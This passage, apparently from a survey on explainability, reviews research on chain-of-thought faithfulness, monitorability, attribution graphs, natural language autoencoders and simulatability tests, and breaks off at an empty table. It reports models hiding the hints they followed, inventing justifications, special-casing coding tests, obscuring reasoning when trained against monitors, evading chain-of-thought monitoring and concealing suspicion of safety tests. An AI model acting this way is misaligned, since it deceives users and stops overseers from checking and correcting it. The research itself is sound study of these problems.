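Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with published weights. He asked each model 498 questions with Anthropic's six types of hint, in his own wording. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. He classified the chains from these cases by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage of chains that each method counted as faithful. It omits the sixth type of hint, which reorders the options and adds no text.

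| Hint | What the model reads | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | A tag beside the question gives C as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | The grading program expects C | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical | Someone took C from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

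Young concludes from the single judge's figures that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure. The other method's figures do not support this, since they count nearly every chain that followed the professor's hint as faithful. A chain can mention the professor and then give other reasons for choosing C, and the two methods classify such a chain differently. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human labels, so it is hard to say which is more accurate.

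The rate also varied widely between models. By the single judge's count, it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly double its figure in Anthropic's study. Young attributes this to his more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as a mention, and possible updates to the model. Rates from hint experiments are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and how mentions were counted.

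People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the reasoning. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though a short answer has little room for any reasons.

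The reasoning chains are often too long to check. Their median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The highest median is equivalent to nearly 3,000 words about one multiple-choice question. On the easier questions, a knowledgeable reader would save time by working out the answer without reading the chain.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), by Zaman and Srivastava, objects to calling a chain unfaithful just because it omits the hint. No step-by-step narrative could include everything a network computes, and a hint may shape the steps without appearing in them. For example, a model that has read the professor's opinion may give more weight to the evidence for C, then write that evidence down and rely on it. The paper reports that for some models, more than half of the chains that failed the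 hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

The objection is sound but limited. Even if the model used every step in such a chain, the chain is incomplete because it omits that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A reader would want to know this if the professor turned out to be wrong.

Resampling can show where a hint takes effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model at different points in its chain of thought and records how the distribution of final answers changes. If 20 percent of the continuations from just before a sentence end in the hinted answer, and 80 percent of those from just after it do, the hint probably worked through that sentence. If the share rises gradually over the whole chain, the hint slightly biased many steps, and a reader would have trouble finding a single step to object to.

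Models also write unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, although less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found reasoning with illogical steps that the same model recognised as illogical when asked about them in a separate run. Such cases were rare, but they can add up over a long task or many parallel attempts.

### Deleting and altering steps

Another way to test a chain is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has to decide whether a loan meets the 45 percent limit from the lending example. It writes that repayments of 300 euros are 33 percent of an income of 900, and answers that the loan is within the limit. A researcher changes "33 percent" to "53 percent" and has the model continue from there. If the model now answers that the loan is over the limit, it relied on that step.

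An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain or may have used the original figures to correct the mistake. Even when the answer changes, the chain may be incomplete, because the model may also have used information that it didn't write down.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) applied such tests to Anthropic's Claude models. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and found that the answers depended heavily on the chain for some tasks and very little for others. They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model's answers depended on its chains more than those of much smaller or much larger models did.

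That pattern need not mean that large models are less honest. A large model can answer an easy question correctly without a chain of reasoning, so deleting the chain doesn't change the answer. A measure of how much a model depends on its chain may therefore partly measure how accurate the model is without one. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-tested the measure on other models, refers to this problem in its title.

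### Removing an object from a photograph

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by changing the evidence rather than the chain. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) did this with eight open models that answer questions about pictures. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph. The researchers measured how much the removal shifted the model's answer probabilities and checked whether its explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention the objects whose removal shifts the probabilities most.

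The measure of the shift is

½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. Suppose the model gives four possible activities probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and these become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 without the backpack. The shift is half of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.3. The researchers then computed the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. Zero means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

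| Task | Explanation after the answer | Chain before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Whether a photograph supports a sentence | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Explanations written after the answer did better for all eight models on both tasks. This is surprising because only the chain could have helped produce the answer. But the correlations are weak in both columns, and noise may account for part of the gap. In a control test on one model, the editor reproduced each picture without removing anything. This still shifted the probabilities by 0.079 on average when the model wrote a chain first, compared with 0.035 when it answered at once. The model writes a different chain for each picture, which can shift the answer for reasons unrelated to the object and so lower the correlation. The study used chains that the models wrote on request, with any built-in reasoning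 mode switched off where possible, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

A simpler score in the same study shows how a test can make explanations look good. An explanation fails only if removing an object from the picture changes the top answer and the explanation omits that object. If the answer changes for 10 pictures in 100 and the explanation omits the object in half of those, the score is 95 percent. The study's average scores were between 89 and 96 percent, mostly because removing one object seldom changed the top answer.

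Herrewijnen and colleagues think that tests that alter the input are unreliable for language models in general. A model may answer differently when someone runs it twice or removes a comma. It may also give the same answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in training. The unedited control pictures partly address the first concern, since they show how much the answers vary when the picture hasn't been edited. The second is less of a problem for the tests than it sounds, because if an explanation attributes the answer to certain words and the answer stays the same without them, there is good reason to doubt the explanation.

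### Judging self-explanations by their use

The same position paper proposes that researchers also judge self-explanations by *actionability*, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. It suggests three uses. A model could put the results of other methods, such as a list of SHAP values, into plain language. It could present arguments for a person to weigh, for example the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also argue for different views before a group decides.

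Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that actionability complements faithfulness and doesn't replace it, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments, which can be useful without revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions conflict unless they apply to different uses. A doctor weighing evidence for a diagnosis or a reader with a good source may not need a faithful explanation, but an applicant contesting a refusal or an engineer fixing a fault needs one. A plain-language version of SHAP values has to match those values, because the language model writing it can add causes that SHAP never found.

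The paper is an argument and tests none of these uses. It recommends experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed and workload with and without self-explanations. Those experiments would have to include wrong answers, because studies it cites found that a model's explanation often persuades people even when its answer is wrong.

### When a task requires written reasoning

A model can read a hint such as "the answer is C" and write C in one forward pass, without needing a chain of thought, so leaving the hint out of its chain of thought is weak evidence that it would also leave out longer reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with harder clues. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose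 from, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to small puzzles. One puzzle gave the answer as the length of some Latin text plus 4,002. METR first measured how often a model could solve each clue without writing anything, and then examined the chains for the clues the model could not solve that way. Out of 21,272 such attempts, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

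METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires an explicit statement in the chain that the model used a clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a chain that works through 16 and then 23 passes METR's test even if it misstates where the numbers came from. Chains often failed the stricter standard even when the clues were complex. METR defends its looser standard by arguing that people who oversee a model mainly want to know what it is doing, which the steps show.

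METR also had another model read the chains of thought, without seeing the clues, and judge whether each answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3 percent of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those that did not. However, clues were very common in the test. If only 1 answer in 100 used a clue, then in every 10,000 answers the detector would flag about 99 of the 100 that used one and 376 that did not, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models follow clues reliably, which may have affected how openly the models wrote about the clues.

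More recent models give similar results. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted simple and complex hints for eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and about 5 with complex ones. For most of the other models, it also fell close to zero with complex hints. The experiment can't show whether a model failed to decode a complex hint or was less willing to follow it after spelling it out.

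Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the eleven models could do the study's long multiplications only by writing out their reasoning, but Claude Opus 4.8 did them nearly as well without doing so. As models improve, they can do more in a single pass, so fewer tasks will require written reasoning. However, Dhoot and colleagues found that models often wrote out hints they could have decoded without writing. The researchers suspect that training has made this a habit, in which case different training could remove it.

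### How training affects the chain

The same team tested four successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. The model followed hints most often after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, but its chains were also most open about doing so. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint pointed to a different one, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage trained it on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It then followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Final training on problems with checkable answers reduced hint-following further without making the chains more open. The test covered only one family of models and 100 questions, so other training methods may have different effects.

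Rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its written reasoning reflects how it reached them, just as it did not make the search agents' citations more faithful. In Anthropic's study, according to Young, such training made models mention the hints modestly more often, then stopped helping. When the researchers instead rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. Exame adds that the models often made up justifications for the wrong answers.

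Directly rewarding honest chains of thought, or penalising those that reveal bad behaviour, can make the chains less reliable as evidence of what a model is doing. Suppose a model learns to pass coding tests by special-casing them, without solving the problem, and its chain describes the trick. If the developer penalises every chain that mentions the trick, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the trick or by no longer writing about it. Only the second option preserves its reward for passing the tests. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor of its chain can make the reasoning obscure while the behaviour continues. Developers who want to use the chain as evidence therefore avoid grading it, and apply rewards and penalties to what the model does.

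### Recent models from OpenAI

OpenAI still had encouraging results in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI's models almost always failed when researchers told them to change how they wrote their chains of thought, which suggested that the models could not easily disguise their reasoning.

By September, OpenAI had reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). *Monitorability* is the degree to which someone reading a model's reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Astra's monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely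 from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The results therefore show more about what the model can do under instruction than about what it does in ordinary use.

Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were also alarmed by Astra's design, a *looped Transformer*, which can run text through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. They worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra itself. If METR is right that chains of thought are informative because models need them, a design that allows more computation between words gives less reason to trust them.

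Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

Written reasoning can also mislead the model that checks it. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's violations. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The checker may have accepted plausible justifications, or models from the same family may miss the same problems. In other studies, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

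## Reasons read from inside a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They compared this reply with the computation inside the network and found that Haiku had used a different method. The reply is therefore not a faithful account of how Haiku got 95, but it is still a good reason to believe the answer, since every step is correct and a reader can check it in seconds.

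### How Haiku added the numbers

Haiku worked along two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

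Haiku's description is partly right, because it did add 6 and 9. But the researchers found no sign that it carried a 1 or added the tens separately. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method. It learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its weights until it produced the right numbers, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

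The component that handles 6 + 9 also turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model had to add 1959 and 36 to predict the date, 1995. When the researchers swapped the component for the one that handles 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The component therefore seems to be a general part of how Haiku adds.

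### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the team found these routes. Reading the network's own neurons is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The method gets around this in five steps:

1. **Build a more readable substitute.** The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers. It does so with *features*, artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million of them. Training penalises both inaccurate copying and having many features active at once.
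2. **Find the active features.** The researchers run a prompt and note which features respond. They label each one by looking at what activates it. For addition, they tried all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
3. **Estimate the influences.** They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. **Prune the graph.** They drop the features and links that contribute least. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links can remain, so people group similar features by hand.
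5. **Test the account.** They change some features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the third step, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. A feature becomes active when its incoming influences add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the feature for 6 + 9 has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from "the first number ends in 6" and 3 from "the second number ends in 9". Together they activate it, but neither would be enough alone.

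This arithmetic also explains why the model needs a memorised table. A feature that detected a total of 5 directly from the two digits would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same digits also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the total influence on the feature is the same for both pairs of sums. If the feature passes its threshold for both correct sums, it must also pass it for at least one of the wrong ones. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular combinations of digits.

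To test their account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed groups of features, setting each to the negative of its normal activity. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku confidently answered 98, in which the tens digit was still correct and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. When the researchers reversed the features for approximate size, the last-digit route did not change. These results are good evidence for two separate routes, though the graph did not predict every digit.

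### What the graphs leave out

The substitute is far from a perfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model instead of Haiku, and their largest substitute chose the same next word as the original on 50 percent of the test prompts. They included only words that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded easy cases.

When the researchers study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute network reproduce the original's numbers exactly. These terms guarantee that both networks give the same answer, so the match is not evidence that they work the same way. The researchers' method of intervening also guarantees some of the effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the original model's answers, because the graph's predictions of those changes could have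 been wrong.

The correction terms have no interpretation, so their contribution stays unexplained. The graphs also treat as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another. They show what information arrived at a position but not why attention moved it there.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing. The evidence that Haiku used two routes to work out the sum is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did nothing like carrying, because the substitute model could have missed a carrying step. The account is more believable because Nikankin and colleagues, who had studied individual neurons in other language models, also concluded that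 the models add by combining many rough rules.

### Checking stated reasons against the graph

The hint experiments in the previous section can show that a hint changed an answer, and a graph can sometimes show how. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do directly. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation, in which the cosine came to 0.8. The graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

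Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's written steps led to the new number instead. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The graph doesn't show why Haiku worked backwards, because that depended on its attention to the user's suggestion.

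A graph can also support a model's stated reason. The researchers gave Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the model had written the word. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems it had also represented.

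Haiku's suspicion of preeclampsia did affect its suggestion, so its explanation was at least partly faithful. A doctor would still have to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. The symptoms in this case were textbook. In a less clear case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

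### Natural language autoencoders

It takes a trained person one or two hours to understand a typical graph, when the method works at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method whose output anyone can read. It starts from an *activation*, the long list of numbers that makes up a model's internal state at one layer and one point in a text. Two adapted copies of the model then work on it:

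1. The *verbalizer* receives the activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

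The paragraphs can score well without being true or even readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. That alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions and penalized it for drifting too far from its earlier style.

In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The response would therefore have misled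 a user about where the answer came from.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, argues that a successful reconstruction cannot show that a description is faithful. Their example is a description that makes two claims about a state: it responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all the reconstructor needs to reproduce the state's numbers. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers.

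In the extreme case, the two copies could develop a private code, in which the verbalizer writes strings that mean nothing to people and the reconstructor learns to decode them. The score would still be excellent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

Their paper predates the criticism but includes several relevant tests. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, so the information was probably not hidden in the exact wording. But a code based on meaning could survive all three changes. For example, the verbalizer might mention a king whenever the activation had some unrelated property, and the French version would still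 mention a king.

The scores fell substantially when the researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove contradictions, but this result is harder to interpret. They point out that the rewriting removes information, which should lower the scores. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, and some of the false ones may have helped the reconstructor.

The verbalizer makes many false claims. For example, it might say that a text names a particular Korean king when the text is only about Korean historical records. Claims were more often correct when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several points in the text. Anthropic stresses in *natural language autoencoders*, its public announcement of the method, that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. The paper's tests support this, though some gains were small, such as a rise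 in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, as one would expect if the score rewards descriptions for being close to correct, even if they are false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and found that deleting true ones reduced the reconstruction's accuracy more than deleting false ones. But all of these claims were about the text the model was reading, which a person can check by reading it. Šekrst and Geld note that the experiment did not test any claim about what the model was doing with the text.

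### Editing a description to test it

The developers' best evidence comes from changing the model's internal state. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The developers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a "mouse", then used the reconstructor to convert both versions into numbers. They added the difference between the two to the model's internal state at the end of the first line. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

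Here the edited description contained the new rhyme, so the change may have just made the model more likely to write the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a note in the model's instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. However, the original behaviour was fragile and hard to reproduce on the public version of the model.

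Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show that a state affects the answer, but they deny that the reconstruction score shows this. They also think the results leave open what the state is. The developers describe it as the model's belief about what earns a reward, but it could also be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

The same question arises when the descriptions suggest that a model suspects a safety test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5 percent of the transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing. This measure of suspicion fell or stayed level when researchers made the prompts more realistic, but the same would happen if the model's internal state reflected only how artificial a prompt looked.

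Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then confirming these by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that the most important uses are detecting hidden goals and deliberate deception, and that in these cases there is no independent truth to check the descriptions against. In one of the developers' tests, automated auditors using this tool found the hidden aim of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its own scoring system. The auditors had no access to the model's training data, but the researchers could grade the auditors' reports because Anthropic had planted the aim and they knew what it was.

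The criticism is slightly overstated, since its own proposals include a partial remedy. Researchers can edit the part of a description that covers what a state does, convert the edit into numbers and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. This doesn't require knowing the hidden goal in advance. It would test whether the state has roughly the effect described, though not whether "belief" is the right word for it. Šekrst and Geld also want developers to separate claims that identify a state from those that explain it, and to mark untested explanations as hypotheses.

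### What a user can learn

Accounts from inside a model are most useful for showing that a stated reason is false or that an answer has little basis. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it gave a famous one that he did not write. Haiku normally declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people because its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Here, its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar, although Haiku could not correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. A user who learned this would have good reason to doubt the title.

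Such an account rarely gives a user grounds to accept an answer. A user who learned that Haiku reached 95 by combining a rough total with a last digit would still have to check that the total was close enough. The schoolbook explanation would help her more, even though it is unfaithful. In the preeclampsia case, the graph shows that the model used a medical concept, but medical evidence is needed to show that the concept fits the patient.

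Few users could obtain these accounts, because both methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually provide for their commercial models. A natural language autoencoder also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so its developers consider it impractical to describe every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, lets the public try the method on open models. The site invites visitors to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English", but the developers' tests don't support a claim that strong.

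## Testing an explanation by predicting the model from it

The methods in the previous section need a model's internal numbers, but another kind of test requires only running the model. A tester reads an explanation, predicts what the model will do with new inputs, and then runs the model to check the predictions. The test measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone can make such predictions when given an explanation.

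### Seven correct predictions out of ten

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and the explanation is that it refuses anyone with two or more recent defaults and approves everyone else. A tester writes ten new applications, five with at least two recent defaults and five with fewer, and uses the explanation to predict the model's decisions. The model refuses the first five, as she predicted, but it also refuses three of the others, who have very low incomes. Seven of her ten predictions are correct, so the explanation scores 0.7. The three errors suggest that the model also uses income, which the explanation left out.

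A less useful explanation could score higher. Suppose it covers only people who earn 900 euros a month, have a stable job and have defaulted twice recently. Any application that fits will be nearly identical to the original, so the model will probably refuse all ten. A vague explanation, such as "the model considers overall financial health", can score well for another reason. The tester has to rely on common sense, and she might still get eight predictions right because most lenders refuse people who are deep in debt.

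To detect vague explanations, researchers can have the tester predict twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor gets the original input, the model's answer and the new input, and makes a prediction. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The explanation's contribution is

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If the tester gets six predictions right without the explanation and seven with it, the explanation added only one correct prediction. This comparison doesn't solve the problem of narrow explanations, which researchers can address by using the same new inputs for every explanation or by separately measuring how varied the inputs are.

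### Early tests with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the *forward* test, students studied examples and then predicted the network's output for new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input and the network's output for it, then predicted the output for an altered version of that input. They made every prediction once without explanations and once with them. The network had got half of the cases wrong, so students couldn't succeed by just giving the true answer. They also had to predict every case, including those a narrow explanation didn't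 apply to.

Only two methods clearly helped in any setting. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent, and an explanation based on prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from about 63 percent. Both gains had a margin of error of about 9 points. The study reports 20 such comparisons, so chance could easily have produced one significant result.

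An explanation can describe one output without helping a reader predict the next. For example, a network rated a film review positive that contained the words "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". It rated the review negative after "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and the ending to "vibrant with devoid events". LIME's explanation of the first rating had given the changed words tiny weights, so a reader could not have predicted from it that changing them would matter.

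The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of −2.9 to +5.2 points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

### Language models that explain themselves

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual test to explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave of their own answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

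For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. People then decided which answer the explanation implied, or that it implied none. The researchers discarded the questions with no implied answer and computed two measures:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions

generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions.

A narrow explanation has low generality because the questions it answers are all alike. On yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77 and 84 percent, and it was nearly the same whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer. Precision also barely correlated with how plausible people found the explanation (about 0.02 at most). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so random disagreement between raters doesn't fully explain the near-zero correlation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training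 models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive.

These earlier studies did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. Later studies did, with conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped predict the behaviour of leading models in seven domains. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied two Qwen models' explanations of their unusual behaviour and mistakes, and found that the explanations did not help any of the five language models used as predictors. After further training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The two papers may disagree because unusual behaviour is harder to explain.

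Many of these studies use language models as predictors because using people is slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can reach an answer without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation was useful.

### How FAX tests its own draft

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use tests of this kind to correct an explanation before a user reads it. Their system, FAX, is a language model with tools for explaining another model. They tried it mainly on three programs that play Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained one program to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Two programs can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so knowing the game is not enough to explain a particular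 program's actions.

FAX answers a question about a player in five stages:

1. **Plan.** It reads the question and the state of the game, and decides what information it needs.
2. **Gather evidence.** It can compute SHAP values, summarise the most important moments of the game so far, or search for a change that would alter the player's action. It can also edit the game state and run the player on the result.
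3. **Draft.** It writes an explanation.
4. **Test.** It splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each uncertain one. It can use only the state editor and the search for changes, because both report what the player actually does.
5. **Revise.** It keeps the claims that survived, removes or rewrites those that failed, and omits or qualifies those that the tests could not settle.

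Suppose the draft states that a player made a stone pickaxe because it was trying to collect iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, FAX treats the claim as refuted.

This test, like others that change one thing at a time, can reject a true claim. If iron and diamonds are both nearby, and either would be enough to make the player craft a pickaxe, removing the iron doesn't change what the player does.

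### The benchmark and its results

Kim and colleagues wrote 41 scenarios, each with a player, a game state and one of four kinds of question:

- **Why:** Why does the player craft a pickaxe instead of a sword?
- **What-if:** Would it change its plan if it knew where a diamond was?
- **Counterfactual:** When will it sleep?
- **Plan:** What will it do in future?

To score an answer, another copy of the language model, the evaluator, reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction gives an edit to the game state and the action the player should then take. For instance, if the answer is that the player avoids monsters, the evaluator might place a zombie beside the player and predict that it will move away. A program makes the edit and runs the player. The evaluator may misread the answer or choose a poor test, but the player's action determines whether the prediction was right.

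The table gives the share of correct predictions. The dashboard shows the output of the explanation tools without interpreting it, and the language model without tools relies on general knowledge of the game. The agent with free use of tools follows no fixed procedure. The last two baselines are versions of FAX. One returns its draft without testing it, and the other rereads and revises the draft without running the player.

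| Method | Why | What-if | Counterfactual | Plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
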